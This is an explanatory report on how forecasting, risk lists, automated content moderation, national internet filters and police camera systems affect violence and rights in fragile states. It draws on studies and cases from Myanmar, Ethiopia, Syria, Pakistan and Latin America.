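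Both peacemakers and defence ministries have taken an interest in ViEWS. According to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to a funder, ViEWS researchers led a session in December 2024 on using the forecasts in Yemen's peace process. About a dozen people attended, including staff of the UN envoy's office. The researchers also supplied data for a forecasting contest run by Canada's defence department and armed forces. The contest does not involve operational use of ViEWS forecasts.

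The British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts for internal planning, but the researchers rarely learn how. The main exception is a project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to release money before conflict causes a food crisis. The project had not started making payments when PRIO reported in February 2026. Anyone can download the forecasts, including the army of a country they cover, so the researchers have no practical way to reserve them for mediators.

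### Lists of risky people

Officers acting on a place forecast go to a street, where they may find nothing and leave. With a list of people considered likely to commit violence, they go to someone's home and may detain a person who has done nothing. The risk scores behind such a list concern what a person might do, whereas an entry on an ordinary watchlist of suspects should rest on something the police believe the person has done. Myanmar's checkpoint system appears to be closer to a watchlist.

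Attacks are so rare that even an accurate-looking forecast will mostly flag harmless people. Suppose 100 of a city's million adults will take part in an attack next year. Software flags 10,000 people, including 80 of the 100 attackers. The seller could truthfully advertise that the software finds 80% of attackers. But 9,920 of the people on the list, or 99.2%, will attack nobody. If the police detain everyone on it, they will lock up 124 harmless people for each attacker.

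The records behind such a score may include arrests, informants' tips and phone contacts. In a post-conflict state, they may also include wartime files on former fighters who have since received an amnesty. A protest organiser who knows many people with police records could score highly. If a past arrest raises the score, each arrest makes the next more likely, even if no court finds an offence.

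This loop is harder to correct than the loop between districts A and B. A victim survey can reveal crimes that the police missed, but no survey can show what a detained person would have done if free. Someone held for a year cannot prove the forecast wrong by living peacefully, and officials can count the absence of an attack as a success.

Most of the public evidence on these lists comes from outside fragile states. Akpinar and colleagues cite three American case studies, mainly of systems that rank people, in which biased police data may have affected whom the police targeted. Human Rights Watch has documented a police platform in China's Xinjiang region that flagged people for investigation. The authorities then sent some of them to detention camps. Some AI companies forbid customers to use their models for such predictions, but police can calculate a basic risk score with only a spreadsheet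 and a list of past arrests.

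## How automated content moderation removes incitement and dissent

Social media companies use software to score posts, much as police use it to score districts and people. In a country with communal killings, a platform has to find a few calls to attack among millions of ordinary messages. Governments use related software to find and block speech they consider a threat.

### From a post to a decision

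Suppose a man posts a call to burn a neighbouring village tonight. The platform runs the text through a classifier, a neural network trained on posts that people labelled as hateful or harmless. The classifier returns a score, say 0.93.

The platform then compares the score with its cut-offs. It may automatically delete a post with a very high score and send a post with a middling score to a human reviewer. It can also show a doubtful post to fewer people, which companies call downranking. A low-scoring post stays up unless a user reports it.

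A woman in the village may copy the threat to warn her relatives. Her post contains the same words, so it may score nearly as high as the man's.

No cut-off avoids both kinds of error. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimated that, on average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, a country whose users publish a million posts a day would have 2,900 hateful posts a day. The table shows what three cut-offs might do in that country, using assumed error rates.

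| Cut-off | Hateful posts flagged | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 870 | 2,030 | 500 | 64% |
| 0.7 | 1,740 | 1,160 | 5,000 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 2,465 | 435 | 30,000 | 8% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.5 flags 1,595 more hateful posts, but also 29,500 more harmless ones. Whether the lower cut-off is justified depends partly on what the platform does with flagged posts. Deleting 30,000 harmless posts a day would silence many people, including the woman who passed on the warning. Downranking them for a week while armed groups are attacking villages would do less harm, but it would also slow the spread of her warning.

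### A day on Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues measured these errors on real posts. They sampled 540,000 of the 375 million public tweets posted on one day in September 2022, and trained native speakers labelled each sampled tweet three times. No cut-off gave both few misses and few wrongful removals in any of the eight languages. GPT-5.1, a much newer general-purpose language model, caught most of the hate speech only by also flagging a great deal of harmless speech.

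Many of the false alarms were rude posts that attacked no protected group. Such posts made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets. The classifiers also flagged people who quoted hateful remarks to report or criticise them.

The same software was much better at ranking tweets. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In the example country, reviewers could find about 1,450 hateful posts a day by reading the 32,000 highest-scoring posts. At one post a minute, that would take 67 people working eight hours each.

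Twitter had too few reviewers to moderate hate speech well. 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months after they appeared, while scams were far more likely to disappear. Tonneau and colleagues simulated what the company's reported staff could achieve with the best public software and found that Arabic would remain effectively unmoderated. Greatly reducing people's exposure to hate would take roughly 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic.

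The study concludes that hate stays online mainly because of how platforms allocate staff. Sharply reducing exposure to hate in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, and doing so in all eight languages would have cost 7.9%. The data cover only Twitter, mostly before it changed owners, and the eight languages do not include Burmese, Amharic or Tigrinya. A company that earns little in a poor country has even less commercial reason to hire reviewers for that country's languages.

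### Scarce examples, dialects and coded insults

A classifier trained on few labelled examples tends to rely on individual words. It then flags harmless posts that contain suspicious words and misses attacks that avoid them. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that over-removal and under-protection usually share this cause. If a platform adjusts only the threshold for flagging posts, it will reduce one error but increase the other.

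The meaning of a word can also depend on where the speaker lives. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin et al., 2025), which collected hate speech in 15 African languages, found that *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Arabic has the same problem on a larger scale. Most Arabic training data come from the standard language and from Gulf and Egyptian dialects, so detection is worse in the Levantine Arabic spoken in Syria and Lebanon.

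Coded insults are even harder to detect. A post that asks young men to "clean up" a district before Friday contains no slur, but local readers may know whom it threatens. In *ALTO*, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) tested existing software on abuse of women in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. The software often missed covert abuse in all three languages and made markedly more errors in Swahili. Further training on about 3,000 locally labelled posts improved the results.

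Collecting such examples is slow because abuse is a small share of all posts. In an earlier sample of 45,000 posts from Kenya, Zhang and colleagues found only 17 that met their definition of abuse against women. Researchers therefore search for known insults, so the training data contains many familiar slurs but few new code words. Native speakers also sometimes disagree on how to label a post, so some of the software's errors come from the labels it is trained on.

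### Tests in Ethiopian languages, Arabic and Burmese

Muhammad and colleagues tested how well software detects hate speech in tweets in four languages spoken in Ethiopia, which the World Bank placed in the conflict category on its last combined list. One of the four, Somali, is also the main language of Somalia. Native speakers had labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive but not hateful, or neutral. The researchers trained a relatively small model on their data from all 15 languages and compared it with GPT-4o, which they gave 20 labelled examples in its instructions.

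The table gives the F1 score for hate. This score combines the share of hateful posts that the software finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and it equals both shares when they are the same.

| Language | Hateful posts in the whole dataset | Specially trained model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya | 2,940 | 85 | 64 |
| Oromo | 2,293 | 80 | 73 |
| Amharic | 2,246 | 78 | 68 |
| Somali | 388 | 33 | 45 |

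Labelled data made a large difference. The specially trained model performed best by a wide margin in the three languages with more than 2,000 hateful examples, but GPT-4o did better in Somali. A score of 45 in Somali could mean that the software misses 55% of hateful posts and 55% of the posts it flags are not hateful.

These scores are probably better than a platform would achieve. The researchers collected posts by searching for hateful words, so 58% of the Tigrinya posts were hateful, about 200 times the average rate on Twitter. In an ordinary feed, false alarms would outnumber correct flags by a much wider margin. Muhammad and colleagues ask others not to use models built on their data to remove posts automatically, and to have native or near-native speakers check the decisions.

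More capable models have not closed the gap in Arabic. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages on harmless posts that resemble hate and hateful posts without slurs or swear words. Qwen3Guard-8B, a safety model built on a language model, missed 9% of the hateful posts in English and 63% in Arabic. PolyGuard missed only 16% in Arabic but flagged 69% of the harmless posts.

A different cut-off would not solve this. On the ranking measure used for the Liberian forecasts, where guessing scores 50%, both models scored only 59% in Arabic, against 84% and 87% in English. Native speakers who labelled the Arabic posts scored about 86% on a comparable measure. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds moderation software. Both models were designed to judge requests to chatbots, so the test is better evidence of a weakness in current tools than of the best result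 a platform could get.

Language models have quickly improved at Burmese. *BURMESE-SAN* (Aung, Montalan and colleagues, 2026) tested them on seven tasks, including detecting hateful posts. The overall score rose from 52 out of 100 for GPT-4o to 66 for GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 72. But the test covers only standard Burmese and leaves out the dialect of Rakhine State, where the army and local mobs attacked the Rohingya minority in 2017.

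### Myanmar in 2017

In 2017, Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. At the time, many people in Myanmar used the internet mainly through Facebook. Sabadin and colleagues report that an assessment commissioned by Facebook found the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

Facebook had little automation that worked in Burmese. Many phones in Myanmar stored Burmese letters with a local encoding called Zawgyi instead of the international standard, so two posts that looked identical on screen could reach a classifier as different text. The company relied heavily on user reports and had few reviewers who could read Burmese.

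Facebook's emergency decisions in Myanmar favoured the stronger side. In September 2017 it banned the Rohingya armed group whose attacks had preceded the army's expulsion of Rohingya civilians. It did not ban the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, until August 2018, a year after the expulsions began. People at the company decided which organisations to ban, so better software would not have corrected this.

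It is uncertain how much violence the posts caused. GDELT Project's *When Facebook is the internet* used differences in mobile coverage to compare places with and without access to Facebook. It found no link in general between access and ethnic conflict. During the Rohingya crisis, however, access was associated with a slightly higher probability of conflict, though the evidence is suggestive. Mobile coverage is a rough measure because it would miss a soldier or militia leader who saw a post in town and then attacked a village with no signal.

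### Ethiopia's Tigray war

By the time war began in northern Ethiopia in November 2020, Facebook already knew what had gone wrong in Myanmar. A 2022 analysis by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the Observer found that the company let users incite violence although it knew the platform was fuelling tensions in Tigray (Africanews, *Court allows case of promoting Ethiopia violence against Facebook to proceed*, 2025). Amnesty International later concluded that the company's systems failed to detect content against Tigrayans while its algorithms amplified it.

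Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told British lawmakers in October 2021 that the company's safety systems supported only two of Ethiopia's six main languages. Facebook's parent company, Meta, set up a temporary operations centre for Ethiopia that November, as the fighting approached the capital. Such a centre can bring reviewers and engineers together quickly, but it cannot produce thousands of labelled Tigrinya posts in a week.

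That same month, attackers killed Meareg Amare, a university professor in northern Ethiopia, after threatening posts about him appeared on Facebook. His son, Abrham Meareg, is suing Meta in Kenya with Fisseha Tekle, a former Amnesty researcher, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation acting in the public interest, according to Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025). They chose Kenya because reviewers in Nairobi handled content from the region.

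The plaintiffs allege that Facebook's recommendation system amplified violent posts. Kenyans.co.ke's *Meta faces lawsuit Kenya over alleged promotion content linked Ethiopia violence* reports that they also accuse Meta of taking too little care in training its algorithms and hiring staff for the languages that the Nairobi centre covered. They want a $2.4 billion fund for victims, according to allAfrica's *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta*. They also want Meta to limit the spread of violent posts with emergency measures like those it used in the United States after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

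Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it because it is not registered in Kenya. The High Court rejected this argument on 3 April 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025). The ruling lets the case proceed but does not decide whether Meta is liable. To win, the plaintiffs will probably have to link specific posts, and Meta's handling of them, to specific harm.

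### Lost evidence of the Syrian war

In Syria the main problem was excessive deletion. In 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos, and it soon removed thousands of recordings of the Syrian war, including footage that activists had uploaded to document attacks on civilians. A video of an execution can be propaganda or evidence, depending on who uploaded it and why, but a classifier that mainly detects weapons and bodies may give both the same score.

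YouTube restored some of the videos after complaints. But an activist who has died or lost access to his account can't appeal, and other people may not know that a deleted video existed. In 2020 Human Rights Watch checked posts it had cited as evidence in its reports on several countries and found that 11% had disappeared.

Investigators in Myanmar face the same risk. Human Rights Myanmar says that platforms often delete violent posts without keeping a copy that a court could later request. The UN's investigators for the country have used AI to sort more than 28 million items of evidence, so a video that looks worthless on its own might help identify the army unit that burned a village. Human Rights Myanmar wants an international rule requiring platforms to preserve such material for independent courts.

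A platform could hide a video of an attack from the public and still store it securely. This would keep the evidence without spreading propaganda, but the archive might identify witnesses and the people who filmed the attack. Access rules would have to keep out the army under investigation.

### Meta's change in January 2025

In January 2025 Meta decided to accept more missed violations in exchange for fewer wrongful removals. It kept automatic scanning for illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, but would wait for a user's report before acting on less severe violations. It also raised the cut-off for deletion and dropped most downranking based on classifier predictions. These changes moved the company towards the top row of the earlier table.

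Meta's own figures for the first quarter of 2025 are consistent with that trade-off. Mistaken enforcement in the United States fell by about half from the previous quarter. Over the same period, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of content views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. These increases are small, and other events may explain part of them. The prevalence figures are also worldwide averages, which can hide a surge of incitement in one language.

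User reports are a weak substitute in some conflicts. A call to attack a village may circulate only in a group whose members all approve of it, so nobody reports it. People in the village may be offline or afraid to report it, much as frightened victims in Bogotá do not go to the police. Tonneau and colleagues object to cuts in human review on different grounds, arguing that software alone leaves more hate online and removes more legitimate speech.

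### Leaving Facebook in Bosnia and Herzegovina

Nejla Asimovic and three colleagues tested whether people who leave social media think better of other ethnic groups, as might be expected if online hostility drives ethnic conflict. They ran the study in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where a war between ethnic groups had ended in 1995. In July 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, they paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for a week and compared them with users who stayed.

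People who left Facebook had a lower regard for other ethnic groups than those who stayed, although the researchers had expected them to become more positive. CSMaP's *How do social media influence ethnic polarization*, an article from the researchers' centre at New York University, reports that the effect was stronger in ethnically homogeneous areas. This may be because people there rarely meet members of other groups in person, so Facebook was one of their few points of contact.

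A similar experiment in Cyprus did not fully repeat the result. Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023), in *Replicating the effects of Facebook deactivation in an ethnically polarized setting*, could not rule out that leaving Facebook had no effect. FORRT's database of repeated studies records this finding under *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*.

Neither experiment supports the claim that a government can improve ethnic relations by shutting down social media. They provide much less evidence about the effects of removing calls to violence. People who deactivated their accounts lost news and messages from friends as well as hostile posts, while a good moderator would remove only a tiny part of what users see. The experiments also measured the attitudes of ordinary users over one week. A post with a professor's address can be deadly without changing average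 attitudes, because it needs to reach only a few people who are ready to kill.

### Takedown orders and monitoring

A government can order a platform to delete a post or hide it within the country. Some orders concern real incitement, and a court may act on a local threat that the company's software has missed. But the legal grounds are often broad. Pakistan, which is in the OECD's high-fragility band, passed a cybercrime law in 2016 that let its telecommunications regulator block content in the interest of "the glory of Islam", national security or public order. The public order ground could cover a call for a peaceful march.

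Platforms have reasons to comply even with a weak order. A company that refuses may face fines, arrests of local staff or a block on its whole service. If the company complies, it removes a post that no classifier flagged and that may not have broken the company's own rules.

Officials who monitor social media leave posts online, but they can collect public posts and rank them with a classifier, as a platform does, using labels they choose themselves. If analysts label past calls to protest as threats, the software will learn to flag new calls to protest. An officer can then use SIM registration records to find the name behind an account. If the classifier flags a post by mistake, the police may visit its author, which is a more serious harm than having a post wrongly removed by a platform.

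Human Rights Myanmar reports that soldiers at checkpoints extract contacts and private chats from young people's phones. The police can use this data to work out who knows whom, even among people who have never posted publicly.

### How a national filter works

A takedown order depends on the platform's cooperation, but a government can use deep packet inspection to act on the traffic directly. Telephone and internet companies install the inspection equipment on their main lines, where it examines each packet, a small unit of data that carries an address and part of a message.

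If a page is not encrypted, the filtering equipment can search its text for banned words. Most traffic is now encrypted, so the filter usually cannot read individual Facebook posts. It can often still detect the name of the site a user wants to reach, and block or slow the connection. The government therefore has less precise control than a platform does, because it can only allow or block Facebook as a whole, including family photographs and warnings about attacks.

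Users can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through an encrypted connection to a computer elsewhere. The filter can then detect only the connection to that computer. To block the VPN, the filter has to recognise it from patterns such as the size and timing of packets. Machine learning is most useful for this task. Engineers train a classifier on examples of VPN and ordinary traffic, and it scores new connections much as a moderation classifier scores posts.

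The same trade-off applies to this filter. If it checks 10 million connections a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will interrupt about 10,000 harmless ones. A hospital or bank may lose its secure link, so a government that depends on foreign trade has some reason to keep the cut-off high. To reduce mistakes, the filter can also contact a suspected VPN server and check how it responds, a method called active probing.

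### The Geedge Networks leak

A leak of more than 100,000 internal documents in September 2025 revealed how Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, sells such filters. Its co-founder, Fang Binxing, helped design China's national filtering system. A group of newsrooms examined the documents with help from Amnesty International, the Tor Project and others (Baumann, 2025, *Investigation reveals that a Chinese company is allegedly exporting censorship technologies*). The documents link Geedge to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan.

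Its main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway. According to Lantern, which summarises research on internet censorship, the research group InterSecLab found that the gateway combines deep packet inspection, active probing, live monitoring of mobile users and machine-learning classifiers. Customers can set different rules for each region. Much of this needs no AI, because exact matching can enforce a list of banned sites or words. Machine learning is used to classify traffic, and it matters most when a user has tried to hide the destination.

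Officials see the results on a dashboard called Cyber Narrator, which can show them who appears to be using a VPN, according to Internet in Myanmar's *Inside Myanmar's Digital Walls*. A filter can therefore also be used for surveillance, and even people whose VPNs work may have attracted officials' attention.

The Geedge leak shows contracts, settings and dealings with governments better than it shows results, but there is some outside evidence from Myanmar. Lantern reports that measurements by OONI, whose volunteers test for censorship around the world, found access to the anti-censorship tool Psiphon "highly limited" from June 2024 to March 2025. The timing alone does not prove that Geedge's equipment was responsible. Human Rights Myanmar says that VPN blocks stop people, especially in rural areas, from uploading evidence of attacks or contacting journalists. Archives cannot preserve videos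 that people were unable to upload.

In Pakistan, Geedge reportedly took over work on the national filter after Sandvine left in 2023, and combined its own technology with equipment Sandvine had left behind. The leaked files on Ethiopia include deployment schedules and exchanges with the government, but less is publicly known about what the system has blocked there.

### Who writes the rule and who can appeal

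Platforms, regulators and national filters can all remove the same call to violence, but they differ in how precisely they can act and in what a person can do about a mistake. The table describes the usual arrangement, though individual countries and companies vary.

| | Platform's own rule | Government order to a platform | National filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | The company | Lawmakers, a regulator or a court | The government or security services |
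| What it can target | A post or account | A post or account, sometimes in one country only | A site, an app or a VPN |
| What the user sees | Usually a notice | Sometimes a notice | Often just a failed connection |
| Where the user can object | The company, and in some cases an outside board | The regulator or a court | A court, if the user can show that a block exists |

A company in California may write a rule without knowing what a Tigrinya insult means, and users in Ethiopia have no vote on it. But the company publishes its rules, and users can often appeal without going to the police. In Myanmar, anyone who complains about a national filter has to tell the authorities that they were trying to reach a banned site. Pakistan's 2016 law allowed people to ask the regulator for a review and then appeal to a High Court, which is a safeguard if the judges are independent and the user learns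 of the regulator's order.

Most appeals processes are designed for people whose posts have been removed. Someone endangered by a post that is still online can report it, but may have no further recourse if the platform leaves it up. After his father's death, Abrham Meareg had to sue in another country.

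## Whether surveillance reduces crime and political violence

Researchers have tested cameras more thoroughly than any other system that governments buy to prevent violence. In the strongest studies, street crime fell by an estimated fifth to a third in the places that police cameras covered. Those studies were done in Colombia, Uruguay and Ecuador, none of which was on the World Bank's last combined list of fragile and conflict-affected states. Officials in fragile states have claimed much larger reductions, but the police figures they cite cannot be used to separate the effect of cameras from the effects of other changes. There is much less evidence on bombings and insurgent attacks.

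### How surveillance could help

A thief who notices a camera may decide not to steal there. If cameras deter crime this way, crime near them should fall soon after they start working, without a rise in arrests, and muggings should fall more than violence inside homes. The thief may also steal on another street instead, so researchers have to count crimes there too.

Cameras can also help police arrive sooner, because an operator who sees a robbery can send the nearest patrol. *Use of Technology to Fight Crimes in Lahore and Karachi* (Feroze, 2024) reports that the planners of Lahore's system hoped to cut response times from 20 minutes to between 7 and 9. If the system worked, recorded response times would fall and police would make more arrests at the scene.

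If recordings reduce crime by helping courts convict offenders, conviction rates should rise and crime should fall gradually as repeat offenders go to prison. Footage can also clear people. In The News' *Living under smart surveillance*, the chief operating officer of Lahore's surveillance system says it spared innocent suspects from police questioning.

Citizens can help by phoning in tips. Good tips should lead to more arrests and weapons seizures before attacks take place. But a trusted helpline, like a trusted police force, also receives more reports of ordinary crime, which can raise the recorded crime total.

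### Why before-and-after figures mislead

Comparing crime before and after surveillance is introduced can overstate or understate its effect. Suppose a district that usually has 100 robberies a year has 140 in one bad year, and the police respond by installing cameras. If robberies then return to 100, the seller can advertise a fall of 29%, although robberies might have fallen without the cameras. The comparison can also hide a real benefit, because police usually act where crime is already rising, as the economist Mikael Priks points out in a report for the Swedish research institute SNS. Authorities also tend to introduce several measures at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them worked.

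The police also decide which crimes are recorded. Pakistan's police are judged by their annual crime statistics, so officers are often reluctant to register thefts and robberies, according to Feroze. If a commander orders them to register every complaint, recorded crime will rise even if actual crime does not, and it will fall again if a successor discourages complaints.

Huawei itself has warned that before-and-after figures can mislead because its systems make it easier to analyse crime rates, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Huawei’s Claims That It Makes Cities Safer Mostly Look Like Hype* (2019). The same objection applies to the company's claim that crime fell by 46% in 2015 in the parts of Kenya with its system. CSIS found a much smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. Nairobi had 7,434 reported crimes in 2017, 10% more than in 2014, according to *Huawei’s surveillance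 tech in Kenya* (Francois, 2020).

A rise in crime after cameras are installed does not prove that they failed. In Islamabad, robberies, burglaries and thefts fell by 6.7% in 2016, when a new command centre opened, but by 2018 they were 24% above their 2015 level. Crime had also risen across Pakistan, and a legislative committee found that half of Islamabad's 1,950 cameras were out of order.

### Official claims in Lahore

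Lahore's Safe City system cost about $150 million and has 8,000 cameras, with Huawei as the main supplier. Officials have announced several large drops in the city's crime.

| Announced | Claimed fall | Months compared | What officials credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 50% | None given | Cameras |
| 2024 | 46% | October 2023 and October 2024 | Stricter choice of station heads, more focus on peak hours |
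| 2025 | 75% | June 2023 and June 2025 | Police strategy |
| March 2026 | 74% | January 2025 and February 2026 | Cameras, AI and joint work with police units |

The 50% figure came from unnamed police sources quoted in *Advanced surveillance keeps crime at bay in Lahore* (Ilyas, 2021). It is hard to reconcile with the cases police registered. Feroze's data show 2,768 street crimes in 2017 and 4,038 in 2020.

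The 46% figure seems to be an arithmetical mistake. Dawn (2024) reported that serious crimes fell 54%, from 5,814 to 2,663. The police apparently announced the share that remained. Dawn also reported the later claim of 75%, which is measured from June 2023, in a year when registered street crime was exceptionally high.

The most recent claim comes from Pakistan's state news agency, APP, in *PSCA system, smart policing reduce crime rate in Lahore by 74pc* (2026). The Punjab Safe Cities Authority, which runs the cameras, compared 4,272 cases in January 2025 with 1,108 in February 2026. Adjusted for February's shorter length, the fall is 71%. The larger problem is that the cameras had already been running for about seven years by January 2025. Repairs and newer AI software may have helped, but so may the work of the city police and the Crime Control Department, which the authority also credited.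 The authority offered no comparison with a city that lacked the cameras.

Other official figures are more modest. Punjab Police's *Punjab Safe Cities Authority 2024 Report* shows that calls about property crime fell only 13% from the year before. That figure covers different offences, and perhaps a different area, but it suggests how much a headline figure can depend on which months and crimes officials choose.

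### What researchers found in Lahore

Tariq and colleagues describe their study as the first evaluation of the effect of cameras on crime in Pakistan. They measured crime using calls to the emergency number, 15, which avoids the problem of police refusing to register a case. They used an interrupted time series, which compares crime after the cameras were installed with the level predicted by the earlier trend. Street crime fell by a statistically significant amount in the short run, but they found no reduction in the long run. They suggest that the authorities used the technology poorly, or that cameras on a few major roads were not enough.

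This is better evidence than the official claims, but the method in its basic form has no comparison city, so the effect of any other change at the same time can be wrongly attributed to the cameras. The Safe City also took over the emergency call centre. If the new centre answered more calls or recorded them differently, the measure of crime changed along with the policing. Tariq and colleagues call for further work that accounts for arrests and effects on neighbouring areas.

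Feroze compared Lahore with Karachi, which had about 2,000 police cameras but no Safe City project, and concluded that Lahore's project had not reduced street crime. The table shows some of the yearly totals of registered cases.

| Year | Lahore | Karachi |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4,043 | 18,502 |
| 2017 | 2,768 | 17,399 |
| 2018 | 3,577 | 17,421 |
| 2020 | 4,038 | 23,804 |
| 2021 | 14,751 | 29,173 |
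| 2023 | 35,573 | 35,689 |

The estimated effect of Lahore's cameras depends heavily on the starting year. Between 2017 and 2020, street crime rose by 46% in Lahore and 37% in Karachi, which suggests the cameras had no benefit. Between 2016 and 2020, it was flat in Lahore but rose by 29% in Karachi, which suggests a substantial benefit. Feroze dates the project's launch to January 2018, but Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the 8,000 cameras were installed in 2016. If the 2016 date is correct, the sharp fall in Lahore's street crime in 2017 came after the cameras were installed.

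The almost ninefold rise in Lahore's registered crime after 2020 is probably due in large part to changes in registration. Police had been recording very little of the city's crime. The survey behind Dawn's *Urban crime* found that about one in eight citizens was a victim in 2016. In a city of about 11 million people, that means hundreds of thousands of victims, compared with 4,043 registered street crimes. The survey covers more kinds of crime, but that cannot explain so large a gap. Repeating the survey in streets with and without cameras would be a much better test of whether cameras reduce crime than either set of official figures.

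Broken cameras make the results harder to interpret. In January 2021 about 1,500 cameras were out of order. A 2022 report found that almost 35% were not fully working and that 2,500 of 7,678 were inoperable, according to ProPakistani's *Broken Surveillance Cameras Put Safe City Project in Jeopardy*. In September 2022 the authority's chief operating officer put the number of defective cameras at about 2,000 and blamed a contractor for abandoning a maintenance agreement (Ilyas 2022, *Two years on, safe city cameras still inoperative*). In June 2024 only 5,259 of 8,000 were working. The lack of a long-run effect may therefore be a result of neglect, and may be weak evidence about what a working network could do.

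### The Taliban's claim in Kabul

The Taliban's interior ministry claims that crime in Kabul fell by 30% between 2023 and 2024. Koha's *The "eyes" of the Taliban*, a republished BBC report, notes that nobody could verify the figure independently. It also notes that the ministry credited motorcycle checks as well as the camera network. These checks could reduce robberies by armed riders even without cameras, and the ministry gave no separate figures for streets with and without them.

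A comparison with the years before 2021 would be even less useful, because the Taliban and Islamic State attacked the city daily then, and the Taliban stopped attacking the government when they took power.

### Better evidence from Latin America

In early 2013, Medellín, Colombia, selected 587 crime hot spots for new cameras, and it installed 448 of them over the next two years. The order depended largely on permits, electricity and contractors, so some dangerous places got a camera long before others. *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (Gómez, Mejía and Tobón, 2020) used these delays to estimate how the cameras affected crime. The study divided the area into squares 70 metres wide and compared changes in crime near working cameras with changes in squares more than 300 metres from any of them.

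Reported crime fell by 19% within 120 metres of a camera, the range within which operators could see clearly. Property crime fell by 17% and violent crime by 26%. The city hired no extra operators, so each watched about 69 cameras instead of 32. The researchers found no clear rise in arrests and conclude that the cameras worked mainly by deterring offenders.

*Police-Monitored Cameras and Crime* (Munyo and Rossi, 2018) studied a more heavily staffed system in Montevideo, Uruguay. More than a hundred people worked in the monitoring centre, and the police said patrols arrived about five minutes after an alert. Crime fell by 19% on streets with cameras compared with streets that got them later. Theft and robbery fell, but assaults and domestic violence did not. The police classed assaults and domestic violence as mainly indoor crimes, so one would expect this difference if the surveillance caused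 the fall. However, the police also increased patrols in these areas, so the estimate combines the effects of cameras and patrols.

Neither study found that crime had moved elsewhere. In Montevideo, theft and robbery fell by 18% in districts without cameras, compared with areas outside the city. Munyo and Rossi interpret this as a benefit of the cameras that spread to other districts, but something else could have reduced crime across Montevideo, since the government was hiring officers and raising police pay at the time. The published version, Munyo and Rossi (2020), reports only that they found no evidence of displacement.

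In Medellín, displacement would have been hard to detect. If two crimes a month moved from one square to the eight around it, each would gain only a quarter of a crime a month. Thieves may also have moved beyond the area the researchers checked. *Police video surveillance and crime* (Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez, 2025), a draft study of a national network of 4,730 cameras in Ecuador, estimates that crime fell by about 33% in the blocks that received a camera but rose more than 300 metres away, for a net reduction of about 12%.

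The Ecuadorian result casts some doubt on the estimate for Medellín, where the comparison squares began at 300 metres. If thieves in Medellín also moved that far, they raised crime in the comparison squares and made the cameras look more effective than they were. Lahore's police told The News that crime rose on the outskirts but not in areas with cameras. Displacement is one possible explanation, but the outskirts were also growing quickly.

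Money spent on cameras could also be spent on police patrols. Gómez and colleagues estimate that $10,000 spent on a camera in Medellín would prevent 0.68 crimes over five years, while the same sum spent on patrols at hot spots would prevent 0.74. But they count the benefit in only one square per camera. A camera with a range of 120 metres covers an area equal to about nine squares, so they probably underestimate how many crimes each camera prevents.

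### What would carry over to a weaker state

Medellín's cameras deterred crime without extra staff, which is the most useful finding for a poor government. In Ecuador the benefits were concentrated in poorer, more densely populated urban areas and lasted for years. A fragile state might therefore benefit somewhat from cameras even if its police are overstretched.

Deterrence depends on offenders believing that a camera increases their risk of arrest. They may stop believing it once they learn that many cameras don't work or that no patrol comes. This could explain the short-lived fall in crime in Lahore, although Tariq and colleagues did not test it. In Medellín, by contrast, the effect on total crime grew over the study period, but the researchers followed the new cameras for little more than two years.

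Using footage as evidence requires more from the police and courts. By January 2016, prosecutors in Montevideo had used camera images in 288 cases. In Lahore, the number of registered street crimes for which the Safe City supplied evidence rose from 455 in 2018 to 2,596 in 2023, but their share fell from 13% to 7% because registered crime rose much faster.

Feroze surveyed 100 Lahore investigators about why they did not make more use of the footage. Workload was the reason for 42% of them, cumbersome procedures for 28%, and broken cameras for only 13%. The average investigator had 171 cases in 2023, which left about two days for each. To get a recording, an investigator had to travel to the centre, hand in his phone, submit the case papers and wait for staff to find the footage and copy it to a disc. An online request system and more investigators might solve these problems, but more cameras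 would not.

The planned AI tools for analysing crime patterns were also missing, according to Feroze. So even a sound estimate for Lahore would mostly measure the effect of cameras, number-plate readers and an emergency call centre, and would provide little evidence about predictive policing.

### Bombings and insurgent attacks

Cameras probably deter a suicide attacker less than a thief, because the attacker does not expect to escape. But cameras can still help police respond and find accomplices. On 15 January 2019 al-Shabaab, the Somali armed group, attacked a hotel in Nairobi. According to Francois, the police command centre located nearby units, sent them to the hotel and retraced the route of the attackers' vehicle. The siege ended in less than 24 hours.

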